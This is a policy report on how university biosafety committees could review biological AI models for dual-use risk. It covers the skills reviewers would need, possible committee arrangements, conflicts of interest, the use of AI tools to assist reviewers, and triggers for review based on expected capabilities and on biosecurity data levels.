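Some of what Livermore lacks does not exist anywhere. Workshop participants noted that there was no established way to assess how easily somebody could turn a computer design into a physical product. A course can teach reviewers to read a model description, but not to make this assessment until someone develops a method.

It is also unclear who will develop one. Brase warned that government funders may not have the expertise to write guidance and will look to research institutions to inform it. In Reno, one participant's IBC had stopped preparing for the 2024 policy because it was waiting for guidance from the funders. Another participant had asked a White House office for help with separate rules on synthetic DNA. The office said no more guidance was coming and asked to hear what the participant and their colleagues ended up doing.

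The workshop is good evidence of what a few well-informed people had experienced, but weaker evidence about biosafety committees, because it was about how to share research and its panellists were mostly scientists, publishers, funders and policy specialists. The National Academies did not verify or endorse their statements.

### What virologists know about AI

An IBC that received a proposal for a model of viral traits would probably first ask a virologist. In *Virologist Opinions*, Walsh and Gronvall (2025) analysed 20 interviews about AI and dual-use research, conducted from May to July 2024. Nineteen were with academic virologists. The interviewees worked at 17 American institutions, and one directed a Biosafety Level 3 laboratory.

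Very few interviewees showed much understanding of the policy debate about AI and biology. Walsh and Gronvall had also planned to ask about methods of evaluating models, such as red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful results. Most interviewees did not know these methods, so after the first few interviews the researchers switched to the simpler question of what evidence would show that an AI model could design a novel pathogen.

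Many first objected that "novel pathogen" had no clear definition. It could mean a slight variant of a known virus or something with a function nobody had seen before. Most then said they would need data from laboratory experiments, and none suggested that computer results alone would be enough.

This standard is sensible for an experimental scientist, but a committee reviewing a model before training cannot apply it, because there are no results yet. Even after training, making a suspected pathogen to check the model could be dangerous, and the interviewees themselves saw significant risks and little benefit in doing so. One participant in the National Academies workshop argued for a lower standard, under which a 50 per cent chance that a model's candidates included something highly concerning would justify precautions. Reviewers who expect the kind of proof they would want in a journal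 article will either approve everything or feel unable to decide.

The sample was small and largely self-selected. The researchers approached 84 people, of whom 54 never replied and six declined because they lacked time or felt they did not know enough about AI. The virologists who agreed to talk may therefore have known more about AI than those who did not.

The interviews are also more than two years old, a long time in this field. Many interviewees doubted that AI could help anyone design a worse pathogen, and most did not yet use it routinely in their research. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Candace S.Y., 2026) describes models that generate genome-scale sequences, AI agents that coordinate multi-step research tasks, and automated laboratories that can partly close the loop between design and testing. The interviewees expected their opinions to change as they learned more,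 and some of those opinions probably have. Walsh and Gronvall called for similar research on biosafety professionals.

### The nearest thing to a test

The study closest to a direct test used laboratory projects. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer recruited 18 experienced dual-use reviewers and 49 synthetic biology students in 2021. Each person assessed up to four real projects from iGEM, an international student competition in genetic engineering. One team proposed using insects to carry protective bacteriophages to crops, and another engineered *E. coli* to make psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, more cheaply for medical research. Participants read four to eight pages about each project, answered questions adapted from federal guidance, and rated the dual-use risk from 1 to 5.

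For two of the projects, the experts used four of the five possible ratings. The researchers had expected experts to agree with each other more than students did, but found no evidence of this. On average, two experts assessing the same project agreed on only five of eight possible precautions. The experts' estimates of the share of current synthetic biology with the potential to be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3 to 100 per cent.

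Greene and colleagues then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen panel of five would contain nobody who wanted to stop a project, assuming that the experts' views were typical of all reviewers. For the insect project, which two of the eight experts who assessed it wanted to stop, the chance is (1 − 2/8)⁵, or about 24 per cent. For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop, it is (1 − 1/8)⁵, or about 51 per cent. Whether anyone on a panel argues for stopping a project could therefore depend on who happens to be a member.

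The students also rated each project before and after answering the detailed questions, and their average rating barely changed. This gives little reason to think that a longer form can replace training.

The study probably exaggerates disagreement in real reviews, because the experts worked alone and the researchers deliberately chose borderline projects. Real panels discuss projects and can ask the investigator for more information. The researchers also could measure only whether reviewers were consistent, not whether they were correct, because there was no agreed right answer.

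None of the four projects was computational. Eleven of the 18 experts reported years of laboratory experience, but only three reported years of "dry-lab" (computational) experience. By the same arithmetic, a panel of five drawn from a pool like this would have about a 40 per cent chance of having no one with computational experience. These reviewers would probably disagree at least as much about a biological AI model, since they would know less about it. Repeating the study with computational projects would be a fairly cheap way to check this.

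### Five skills for computational review

A list of the skills needed for computational review should start from what biosafety reviewers can already do. Professional credentials are a poor guide to this, and the work reviewers do now is a better one. ABSA International opposes requiring credentials to become a biosafety officer, partly because many people cannot qualify for them until mid-career.

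| Skill | Nearest thing reviewers do now | What computational review adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a model description | Reading a registration that lists a host, a vector and an inserted gene | Working out what goes into the model, what comes out and which earlier model it builds on |
| Judging training data | Looking up an organism's risk group | Asking which traits the data link to which sequences, and what the developers left out |
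| Estimating capability before training | Predicting what a gene will do in a new host | Comparing the plan with similar models and existing tools, and saying how confident the estimate is |
| Understanding release and fine-tuning | Checking permits and agreements for moving materials | Knowing what users could do with the weights, the code or an API |
| Weighing information hazards | Reviewing some laboratory projects for dual-use risk | Judging harm that comes from knowledge alone, and deciding who should see the review |

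Suppose the microbiologist's colleague registers his model for predicting which antibiotics will fail. He plans to fine-tune an open model of bacterial DNA on 20,000 public genomes, each paired with laboratory records of which drugs worked.

A reviewer who can **read a model description** will see that the model takes in a genome and returns a list of drugs, and doesn't write new sequences. She will also ask about the open model it was built on, which has its own abilities. Workshop participants suggested that developers write "model cards", short documents that describe a model's development, data, uses and capabilities. These would help, but a reviewer still has to think about uses the developer did not intend. One participant gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Other scientists adapted it to design proteins that bind to a chosen target.

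Looking up the risk group will not help a reviewer much when she **judges the training data**. The pairing of genomes with drug results matters more than the species, because the model will learn whatever connects the genomes to the results. Leaving data out can also change what a model can do. EvolutionaryScale removed millions of viral sequences from the training data for its protein model ESM3. The model remained useful for most purposes but became worse at some tasks, such as predicting viral fitness, which also made it less useful to vaccine developers.

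**Estimating capability** is the hardest skill, and the field has the least to teach about it. A reviewer can at least ask how similar models have performed. She should also know what older software can do. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the workshop that tools without AI perform comparably on certain tasks, including predicting viral traits. In our example, hospitals can already grow a patient's bacteria and test drugs on them, so the model would mainly save time. Developers can sometimes test for a worrying ability with a harmless stand-in, as EvolutionaryScale does. Reviewers could also state high, medium or low confidence in their dual-use assessments, as intelligence analysts do and as a participant in Reno suggested.

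The colleague wants to put his weights online. A committee member reviewing this plan must **understand release and fine-tuning** well enough to ask what he will post and what others could add to it. Workshop participants disagreed about which form of release was riskier. Some worried most about packages that run on any computer with little effort, while another pointed out that people can adapt source code in ways its author never expected. Brase doubted that partial release would work for some tools, such as a system for designing biology, because a person either has access to such a system or does not.

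**Weighing information hazards** goes against some good biosafety habits. After an accident, a laboratory should usually tell others what went wrong. A scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, replying in Issues in Science and Technology, pointed out that sharing lessons about security failures can help people who want to cause them, yet institutions often ask the same experts to handle both safety and security. A committee that discusses how somebody might misuse a model would also have to consider what its minutes reveal, because NIH expects it to post them online.

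Reviewers also differ in how much risk they will accept. When James Diggans and his colleagues asked for opinions on publishing their test of DNA screening, the most cautious reviewers tended to have outsized influence, because the team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. EvolutionaryScale's outside experts agreed fairly easily, perhaps because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. A narrow question makes agreement easier, but it could lead reviewers to miss a danger a few years away.

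### Checking a committee's roster

An institution can compare its own committee with this list in an afternoon. It should not rely on members to rate themselves, because experts and students in the iGEM study had very different backgrounds but did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the projects or how confident they were in their ratings.

It would be better to ask what each member has done. Fine-tuning a model, releasing scientific software and serving on a dual-use panel are all relevant experience. The institution could also give everyone a one-page description of a harmless invented project and, before any discussion, ask for short written answers on each of the five skills. A scientist who builds biological models could then mark the answers about the model, and someone with biosecurity experience could mark the rest.

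The results for a small hypothetical committee might look like this.

| Member | Model description | Training data | Capability | Release | Information hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety officer | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Bacteriologist | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Virologist | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Bioinformatician | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Public health official (outside member) | No | No | No | No | Partly |
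| Retired software engineer (outside member) | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |

This committee has more relevant expertise than its members' job titles suggest. Three members can judge training data, and one of the outside members understands software releases. Only the bioinformatician can fully interpret a model description. Nobody on the committee can confidently estimate a model's capabilities, which is probably true of most committees.

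She is also the member most likely to have a conflict of interest. At a small university, the one person who understands biological models may well be the applicant or a collaborator on the project, so she cannot take part in approving it. The institution should therefore check the roster again without her. Here, that would leave two people who can partly follow a model description and nobody who can follow it fully. The institution could train one of them further, appoint another specialist or arrange for outside advice.

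Not every reviewer needs every skill. A bacteriologist on the committee doesn't have to learn how to fine-tune a model, but she should be able to recognise when a project needs someone who can. A biosafety officer needs at least that ability, because investigators usually come to the officer first.

### What AI developers lack

People who build biological models often know as little about biosecurity as biosafety officers know about AI. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation that builds and funds models of human cells, told the workshop, "We're new to this space." His organisation had struggled to find good resources for deciding what to release, and developed its own risk framework with help from outside experts. Sean Ekins was in a similar position, with no training in dual-use research.

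Biologists, too, may know little about biosecurity. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, until he joined a federal advisory board on biosecurity. He said most other biologists had not heard of it either. He added that scientists tend to be optimistic about their own work and often do not see its risks.

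Developers and biosafety staff also have different habits. Computer scientists usually share their work openly, and Gitter noted that many developers of these tools do not care about journal publication and post their models online. These developers may never meet an editor or peer reviewer who could raise a concern, let alone an IBC.

Patangay nevertheless thought that researchers were better placed than funders to assess risks, because they know their own models best, and suggested that funders give them the tools and training to do it. He is right that a committee needs the developer's knowledge. But if the only question on a registration form is whether a project has dual-use potential, developers with no biosecurity training may honestly answer no. They can answer much more reliably about what data they will use, what the model will produce, which earlier model they are building on and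 what they plan to post online. The reviewers can then work out what those answers mean for security.

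## Who should review computational projects

American institutions can decide who reviews purely computational projects, because no federal rule assigns that job. A university could train its existing IBC, add a specialist to it, hire consultants, use the IRE, set up a new panel or share one with other institutions. Most universities would probably do best to have biosafety staff identify the few projects that need attention and send those to a group with computational expertise. Nobody appears to have compared these arrangements in practice, so this advice is based on reasoning and on committees' experience with other new subjects.

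### Whether biosafety committees are the right body

Members of institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) know how to contain microbes, but that knowledge is little help once a computational model is online. If reviewers would have to learn most of what they need through training, an institution might reasonably prefer to train people who already understand these models.

Committees are also short of time. Hanke and colleagues warn that adding reviews of AI models to existing review boards' work without adding capacity could make both kinds of review worse. An IBC that spends an hour reviewing a protein model has an hour less to review a project that will inject mice with a live virus, which is much more likely to hurt somebody this year.

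NIH's August draft could increase or reduce IBCs' workload. The wider remit and a new requirement to post all incident reports online would add work, while delegated review and an exemption for some clinical trials would save some. The extra pathogen work may be smaller than it looks, since most IBCs already oversee dangerous research that NIH does not require them to review, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

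Another objection is that computational projects never reach an IBC. A scientist who does only computational work has no reason to fill in a form about hosts and vectors. The July 2026 policy offers a way round this for federally funded work, because the institution's designated contact must certify funding applications. That official will see computational proposals that the biosafety office never would, and could forward those that need closer review.

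This does not help with companies and independent programmers who take no federal money. Hanke and colleagues reply that most developers of biological models are academics or work at other research institutions. That may be true, but counting developers gives a student who builds a small classifier the same weight as the developer of a model trained on genomes from every branch of life. The major developers that Hanke and colleagues suggest for testing their reviews, the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub and the Arc Institute, are not universities, and a company developed ESM3. University IBCs could therefore review most projects and still miss several of the most capable models.

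The case for IBCs is that they already exist and know their own institutions. A member may know that the group proposing a design model works down the corridor from a laboratory that could build the designs. An outside expert reading the same form would miss this.

IBCs' authority is harder to transfer to computational projects. An IBC can stop a laboratory project because NIH makes the IBC's approval a condition of funding, but that condition does not cover models. An institution would have to write its own rule, as the Van Andel Institute did, to make a refusal binding.

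IBCs and their staff are therefore better suited to noticing computational projects than to deciding on them. Still, at a meeting described in NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026), members of the American Society for Microbiology suggested giving biosafety officers more power and autonomy.

### How committees gained expertise before

IBCs and biosafety officers have taken on new subjects several times. *Trends in Demographics Among Biosafety Professionals* lists the 2002 rules on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government controls most tightly, among the regulations that changed officers' jobs. Some universities seem to be treating the July 2026 policy as another such subject. UCLA (2026) announced it in its IBC news, and the University of Michigan includes it in its *IBC Policies & Guidelines*, although web pages are only weak evidence of who will do the work.

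The most useful precedent for computational review is probably NIH's rules on gene drives, which it proposed in August 2023. The final notice (NIH, 2024) set minimum containment, explained how to assess the risks and gave IBCs and biosafety officers additional responsibilities, effective 30 September 2024. The August 2026 draft would require a committee reviewing organisms modified with gene drives to have a voting member who can assess ecological or environmental risks, and would let it use a consultant if necessary. NIH could do the same for biological AI models by specifying the expertise that committees lack and letting small institutions get it from outside. The gene drive rules took a little over a year from proposal to implementation, which is fast for a regulator but slow relative to the pace of AI development.

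Human gene transfer, in which doctors put genetic material into patients, is a less encouraging example. CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements* explains that under the current Guidelines a committee must include, or have access to, expertise in human gene therapy. But NIH has been narrowing how it wants committees to use that expertise. NIH (2018) proposed making their role in these trials consistent with their role in other research, and gave the review of consent forms, which ethics committees already check, as an example of a duty to reconsider. The August draft would limit IBC review mainly to products that can shed, replicate or integrate into a patient's DNA, riskier procedures such as spraying a product into the air, and trials that give people disease-causing microbes. Committees would concentrate on biosafety questions such as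 how staff administer the product.

After four decades, the role of IBCs in gene therapy is shrinking back towards containment. A duty to judge information hazards could shrink in the same way, since it is even further from their normal work.

It is hard to find evidence that any of these additions improved decisions. The experienced dual-use reviewers in the iGEM study disagreed widely, and the practitioners in Reno were unsure what the key words in their policy meant. A new specialist can explain a project to the committee, but the members also need an agreed standard for judging it.

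### Comparing the options

Training the existing IBC costs little and preserves its local knowledge. Zhang (2026), in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, recommends mandatory training on dual-use dilemmas for committee members, investigators and research students, using real cases such as the dispute over bird flu experiments. Zhang describes the evidence for stronger institutional oversight as "consensus-based", meaning that authoritative documents agree on it, which does not show that it works. Training could plausibly teach a bacteriologist to recognise a project that needs expert attention, but it is much less likely to teach her to estimate the capabilities of a model that has not yet been trained.

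Appointing a specialist fills that gap more quickly. If the committee has room for only one, a computational biologist is usually a better choice than a machine-learning researcher, because the risk depends on what the model's predictions mean for a real organism. The machine-learning researcher will know more about fine-tuning and release, and could advise when a project raises those questions. However, a lone specialist has too much influence: if nobody else can follow the model description, her opinion becomes the committee's, and nobody will notice if she is wrong. Appointing two specialists would be considerably better.

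**Consultants** let the committee match the expert to the project. A consultant from another university is also less likely to be the applicant's friend. But somebody has to realise that the committee needs a consultant, which takes at least some training. Consultants also do not vote, and they are no longer involved when the developer decides a year later to release a larger version.

The IRE is an attractive option because many institutions will have to create one by January 2027 anyway. CITI Program notes that the July policy does not assign its new functions to any particular office, so institutions have some freedom in how they organise the work. An institution could put IBC members on its IRE, as the policy encourages, and add people with computational expertise. The computational experts should be in addition to the five required members, who must be life scientists, because a pure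 computer scientist might not count.

The IRE would also suit sensitive discussions, because institutions must protect any sensitive information its members see, for example with non-disclosure agreements. An IBC has to post its minutes, though it can redact parts of them. But at a university with hardly any dangerous gain-of-function proposals, the IRE might meet so rarely that its members never become good at reviewing them.

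**A separate panel** could have exactly the right members but would be expensive. The closest cost figures are for institutional review boards (IRBs), the ethics committees for research on people. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 report in which annual IRB budgets ranged from about $295,000 to $2.5 million, depending on the number of studies and staff. A panel for a handful of models would cost far less but would still need a chair, an administrator and members' time.

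A separate panel would also split the review of projects that mix computation and experiments between two committees. The university would have to decide which committee went first, and what to do if one approved the design and the other refused the experiment. Lawrence Livermore extended its existing reviews instead of setting up a new panel.

**A shared panel** makes most sense for small institutions, which may never see enough cases to justify their own experts. Its members would see many more projects and would usually come from outside the applicant's department. Biosafety has a precedent for this, since some institutions already use an IBC that an outside organisation administers. Participants in the National Academies workshop suggested a federal advisory group that could give consistent answers about particular cases, and Zhang proposes a national panel for complex or contentious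 ones.

The American Society for Microbiology has a similar system for its journals, in which editors flag worrying papers and a diverse group of experts discusses them. Michael Imperiale told the workshop that the society had asked authors for changes but had never rejected a paper on biosafety or biosecurity grounds. That could mean few papers are dangerous or the reviewers are lenient. He also thought publication was far too late to intervene. Still, the system shows that a shared group can handle the difficult cases without reading every paper.

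A shared panel would know little about the applicant's institution and could only advise unless its members agreed to be bound by its decisions. If every proposal had to go through it, investigators would probably resent the delay, as they did when NIH controlled recombinant DNA work from Bethesda. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* proposes a much stronger central body that could make regulations. But many of the powers it describes, such as certifying containment facilities and registering high-level laboratories, concern buildings, so the agency would need additional authority to oversee models.

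The best arrangement therefore depends on how many biological models an institution's scientists build and on which committees it already has. The following suggestions are untested.

| Institution | Reasonable arrangement | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Large university with several groups building biological models | Biosafety staff make the first selection; an IRE with at least two computational members reviews the rest | Members often know the applicants |
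| University with one or two such groups | A trained IBC makes the first selection; consultants advise on the rest | The only local expert may be the applicant |
| Small college | The biosafety officer or grants office refers unusual projects to a shared panel | A suitable panel may not exist yet |
| Computational institute without a laboratory | A small panel with outside members, or a shared one | There is no IBC to build on |
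| Company without federal funding | An internal ethics board with outside reviewers | Nobody can make the company follow their advice |

### Conflicts of interest

Hanke and colleagues propose a process in which an academic investigator flags her own model for review. They acknowledge that she might not do so if she expected the review to cost money or endanger future funding. A form on which she reports facts and leaves the judgement to reviewers would reduce the temptation to avoid review.

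Reviewers can also have conflicts of interest. Under NIH's draft, an IBC member whose own project is under review could still answer the committee's questions and count towards the quorum. The bioinformatician on the hypothetical committee could therefore explain her model to five colleagues, who could then hold a valid vote without knowing whether she had left out something important. Requiring a qualified outside reader whenever the committee's only expert is the applicant would solve this with fairly little effort.

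The IRE has a different weakness. Under the July policy, its members write the risk-benefit analysis with the investigator, and a reviewer who has helped draft a case for funding may find it hard to conclude that the work should not go ahead. The policy does not govern reviews of purely computational work, so an institution that gives such work to its IRE could have the investigator supply the facts and the reviewers write the judgement themselves.

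Even scrupulous committee members can have a conflict of interest, because they work for an institution that wants grants and publications. In companies, Hanke and colleagues warn, commercial interests may take priority over a review that delays a product. Funders are further from the project and can refuse to pay for it, but may not have reviewers who understand it. A shared panel that charges fees would have a reason to keep its customers happy. Outside experts can have conflicts too, since the person best qualified to judge a new protein model may be building a competing one and would gain from both a delay and an early look at the plans. Institutions should therefore ask outside reviewers to declare competing projects as well as friendships and financial ties.

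### Whether AI tools can help

Committees that lack time and expertise may want to use a language model to help review projects. Hosseini and colleagues examined this use of AI by IRBs, IBCs and the committees that oversee animal research. They conclude that AI can support reviewers but should never make the final decision, and that institutions urgently need guidance on its use.

The trials they describe come mostly from the other two kinds of committee. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh used models from OpenAI and Google to look for common errors in animal research protocols before human experts reviewed them all. The tools' average precision, the share of flagged errors that were real, was at least 80 per cent. They had trouble with information in tables, including how protocols classified drugs and animals' pain. Precision matters because false alarms waste staff time, but it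 doesn't measure how many errors the tools missed. A program that flagged only the ten most obvious mistakes in a hundred protocols could have perfect precision.

Another team gave three chatbots ten ethics cases. The chatbots suggested improvements and identified conflicts of interest and vulnerable participants, but they were inconsistent about quorum rules and gave incomplete risk assessments. The researchers did not assess the quality of the advice. In a separate preliminary review of 42 custom chatbots for IRB applications, only five could describe what an IRB does, what it reviews and what informed consent normally requires.

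These results, including one chatbot's failure to understand quorums, are a poor guide to current systems and a poor reason to reject AI assistance. One of the three chatbots was Google Bard, which Google has since replaced with Gemini, and language models have improved greatly. Hosseini and colleagues also cite preliminary studies in which AI models could troubleshoot work with microbes better than experienced microbiologists.

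These tools may even suit computational projects better than laboratory ones. Hosseini and colleagues argue that AI cannot properly assess a laboratory's facilities, equipment and staff, but a modelling project consists largely of text, data and code, which a language model can read. For the model that predicts antibiotic resistance, a tool could list the training datasets, identify the open model underneath, explain unfamiliar terms to the bacteriologist and point out where the code differs from the registration form. A person could check each of these answers against the project's files, but could not check a judgment about whether the project's benefits justify its risks in the same way.

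Hosseini and colleagues also suggest using AI to find similar past applications, so that a committee treats similar projects consistently. This should work for common laboratory projects, but committees have hardly any past decisions on computational projects to compare. The anonymised registry of decisions that Hanke and colleagues propose could eventually supply some.

Other problems will remain however good the models become. An application may contain unpublished designs, and the reviewers' notes may describe how somebody could misuse them, so neither should go into a commercial chatbot without firm guarantees about how the data will be handled. An institution can run a model on its own computers instead, but the staff and equipment may cost as much as the tool saves. And if an investigator uses a model to write her risk statement and the committee uses the same model to assess it, the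 assessment may miss the same risks that the statement left out.

Relying on AI can also erode people's skills, and reviewers who are new to computational biology might never acquire them. Hosseini and colleagues think AI could be useful after people finish their own review, to look for issues they missed. A committee could follow that order by having each member write down her concerns before seeing the tool's list. Members might still need the tool to explain some technical terms first, or they would have little to write.

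Hosseini and colleagues know of no committee that has given an AI system a vote, but they want federal rules to bar AI systems from voting or counting towards a quorum. The rule would matter most for a small IBC that struggles to find a fifth member who understands the work.

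## Deciding which projects need review

Reviewers will have time to look closely at only a few computational projects. Most of the rest are harmless, so an institution needs a quick way to identify those that need several hours of expert review. Hanke and colleagues propose two tests, one based on a model's expected capabilities and the other on its training data. Committees can use both today for single-purpose models, but neither gives a clear result for general-purpose models. The data test would also flag a lot of ordinary protein research if committees took it literally.

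### The two triggers

Hanke and colleagues divide a risk-benefit review into five parts: a trigger, a review of the risks, a review of the benefits, a step that combines the two, and measures to reduce the risk. They regard building biological models as beneficial by default, so the trigger concerns only possible misuse. A project goes on to the other four parts if it meets at least one of these criteria:

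1. The developers can reasonably anticipate that the model will have a capability of concern, meaning an ability that could enable large-scale harm, such as predicting changes that make a pathogen more dangerous.
2. The developers plan to train the model on sensitive data, meaning anything at levels 1 to 4 of the Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL), a proposed scale from 0 to 4 that ranks biological datasets by the harmful capabilities they could give a model.

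Reviewers can apply both criteria before training starts because developers usually build a biological model for a particular task. The developers of EVEScape, for example, set out to predict immune evasion. Hanke and colleagues contrast this with general-purpose AI, which can develop dangerous abilities that nobody intended. They advise developers to assume that they will succeed.

Hanke and colleagues propose that principal investigators at universities flag their own projects, and that funders check again when they review grant applications. Companies would rely on an ethics board. The process would be voluntary at first. If it proves useful and feasible, they would make it compulsory for models that could contribute to a pandemic.

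### Where the list of capabilities comes from

The main list comes from *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025). For each experimental outcome in the 2024 federal policy, it lists what an AI model would have to do to help someone reach that outcome. For example, the policy covered experiments that alter a pathogen's host range, so the matching capability is designing genetic changes that would alter that range.

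The list keeps the policy's two categories. Pannu and colleagues prioritise Category 2, pathogens that could cause human pandemics, because an outbreak can keep spreading, whereas the harm from a toxin is self-limiting. In May 2025 they considered only one of their examples, generating viral variants that evade immunity, to be fully realised and validated.

Pannu and colleagues chose capabilities over a list of dangerous pathogens because biologists can now move traits between organisms, and because a list can give false reassurance about anything that isn't on it. They concede that pathogen lists are easier to follow.

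The capability list also has problems as a tool for sorting projects. Pannu and colleagues wrote it to guide tests of finished models, and they describe the entries as generic. Some entries are also easy to misread. One covers AI models that use a pathogen's genome to predict how an outbreak would spread, but not ordinary epidemic simulations based on patterns of contact. The federal policy behind the list is no longer in force, but the seven outcomes in its July 2026 replacement cover most of the same ground. Hanke and colleagues also count models that could help someone get around existing safeguards, such as screening of DNA orders.

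### How the data levels work

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposed the data levels to control access to new datasets. Each level describes what a model could learn from the data.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or other organisms whose cells have a nucleus | Managed access, for checked users |
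| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range and stability outside the body, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval for each use |
| BDL-4 | Versions of those traits stronger than in known natural viruses, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

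A biosafety officer could easily confuse BDLs with Biosafety Levels because the names are similar, but the two scales are unrelated. *Staphylococcus aureus* normally requires Biosafety Level 2, while its genome is BDL-0. All data on bacteria and toxins is BDL-0, however dangerous the agent, because levels 1 to 4 cover only viruses. The capability trigger therefore has to catch any worrying project that involves bacterial or toxin data.

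There is some evidence that the choice of training data affects what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect organisms with cell nuclei, and the model made poor predictions about human viruses. Those predictions improved after other researchers trained it further on human viruses.

The ranking of the upper levels is less certain. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more useful to a model than its sequence alone. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that the scale would need revision if large models can learn enough from sequences. They call the levels hypotheses for further testing.

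### Comparing the triggers

The data trigger is easier to check because an investigator knows which datasets she plans to use, and a reviewer can look them up. The capability trigger is closer to what matters, but before training, a model's capability is a prediction. The two triggers can lead to different decisions about review, as in these invented projects.

| Project | Capability of concern? | Data at BDL-1 or above? | Sensible result |
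|---|---|---|---|
| Predict which antibiotics will fail, from bacterial genomes | Debatable: drug resistance is on the list, but the model only reads natural genomes | No | Quick look, then proceed |
| Identify viruses in diseased tomato leaves | No | Yes, BDL-1 | Quick look, then proceed |
| Predict which flu strains will escape immunity, to help choose vaccines | Yes | Yes, BDL-3 or 4 | Full review |
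| Train a general protein model with viral proteins removed | Unclear | No | A specialist decides |
| Train a model to design enzymes that digest plastic, using only bacterial enzymes | No | No | Proceed |

The breadth of BDL-1 is a problem well beyond plant virus research like the tomato project. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveyed 1,196 models and found information on training data for 1,009. The Protein Data Bank, which holds protein structures, was used for 159 models, and UniProt, which holds protein sequences, was used for 93. Both public databases include proteins from viruses that infect people, and Hanke and colleagues would review a model if "any" of its training data were BDL-1 or above. Unless the developers filtered those proteins out, the data trigger would cover between 16 and 25 per cent of those 1,009 models, depending on how many used both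 databases.

Hanke and colleagues expect to review only a small fraction of models, so they presumably did not intend this. Bloomfield and colleagues designed the scale to control newly created data, not archives that anyone can already download. Until somebody resolves the mismatch, an institution could take a quick look at projects that use only BDL-1 data and reserve full review for those that use data at BDL-2 or above or are likely to produce a capability of concern. But a large model might learn more from BDL-1 data than that rating implies.

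The triggers also apply only to people who build models. Neither trigger strictly covers a scientist who uses an existing model to redesign a viral protein. An institution that wants to review such projects can ask the capability question about the design the scientist hopes to produce.

### The argument over "reasonably anticipated"

Bloomfield and colleagues criticise federal dual-use policies for asking scientists whether a result is "reasonably anticipated". They consider the phrase too vague for people who may not be experts, and want technical rules that leave little room for local judgement and treat similar cases alike. Experienced reviewers in the iGEM study disagreed with one another, which supports their view. Hanke and colleagues cite that study when they concede that the phrase is subjective.

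Yet Bloomfield and colleagues define each of their own levels from BDL-1 to BDL-4 as data "reasonably anticipated" to let an AI system learn certain things. The data trigger will be objective only when somebody replaces those definitions with lists of virus families, data types and quantities. They propose that Congress create an expert Pathogen Data Board to do this. (Hanke and Pannu are authors of all three papers, so this is an unsettled question within one group of researchers more than a dispute between rivals.)

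The phrase would be hard to do without. A rule that needs no judgement has to list everything dangerous in advance, and Pannu and colleagues think pathogen lists fail to do this. The phrase causes little trouble for a narrow model, since reviewers can assume that the developer will achieve the stated goal. Most of the difficulty comes from uses the developer does not intend. For example, Hanke and colleagues note that a model that designs antibodies against flu could be misused to improve the virus.

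A committee could replace the phrase with two plainer questions: what will the model do if the project succeeds, and could someone else get it to do something on the capability list without much extra work? The investigator can answer the first, but the second requires a reviewer with computational expertise. A few worked examples would help reviewers answer it consistently.

### General-purpose models

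Foundation models learn broad patterns from huge collections of sequences. Other people then adapt them to many tasks, so the developer has no single goal for a reviewer to assess. For these models, Hanke and colleagues say only that researchers should consider carefully whether a capability of concern applies.

The data trigger does not settle the matter either. A model trained on viral sequences needs review even if nobody intends to use it on viruses. If the developers leave those sequences out, as the Evo 2 team did, the model may not need review, although others can add the data later. Hanke and colleagues want reviewers to ask how easily someone could modify a foundation model, but that question is part of the risk review, which a model with filtered data might never reach.

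A foundation model may be mediocre at a task until somebody adapts it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes a study in which general-purpose DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting gene expression (how active a gene is), though fine-tuning might close the gap. Such adaptation is common. Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 models in its dataset were fine-tuned versions of earlier ones, and 58 of those were based on ESM-2, a single family of protein models. A decision about one foundation model can therefore affect dozens of later projects.

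A 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ computing operations, but the government revoked it in January 2025. A threshold like this is easy to apply, but a small model trained on data about dangerous pathogens could be more worrying than a huge one trained on soil bacteria. Epoch AI thinks that data limits biological models more than computing power does, and most of the models in its survey were fairly small.

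The safest course for a university is probably to have someone with computational expertise review every new foundation model, even if it meets none of the review triggers. Few institutions will have more than one or two a year. For fine-tuned models, reviewers should ask what the original model could already do, because its training data may have been harmful even if the fine-tuning data is harmless.

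### How common worrying models are

Nobody has measured what share of computational projects would justify a full review. The two largest surveys give only a rough idea.

Epoch AI looked for models released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards in 3.2 per cent of them. More than half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models, the most capable general AI systems. Among models that were not frontier language models, 1.4 per cent had documented safeguards. Only 2.5 per cent of the full set had a documented pre-release risk assessment. Developers had published the weights for about 23 per cent of the full set and the code for running the model for about 58 per cent.

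An AI system extracted most of this information from papers, and people examined only 72 models in full. They also checked every reported safeguard, which would remove false reports but would not find safeguards the AI had missed, so the true figures could be slightly higher. The survey has little information on models that drug companies keep private, and it counts precautions rather than dangerous models.

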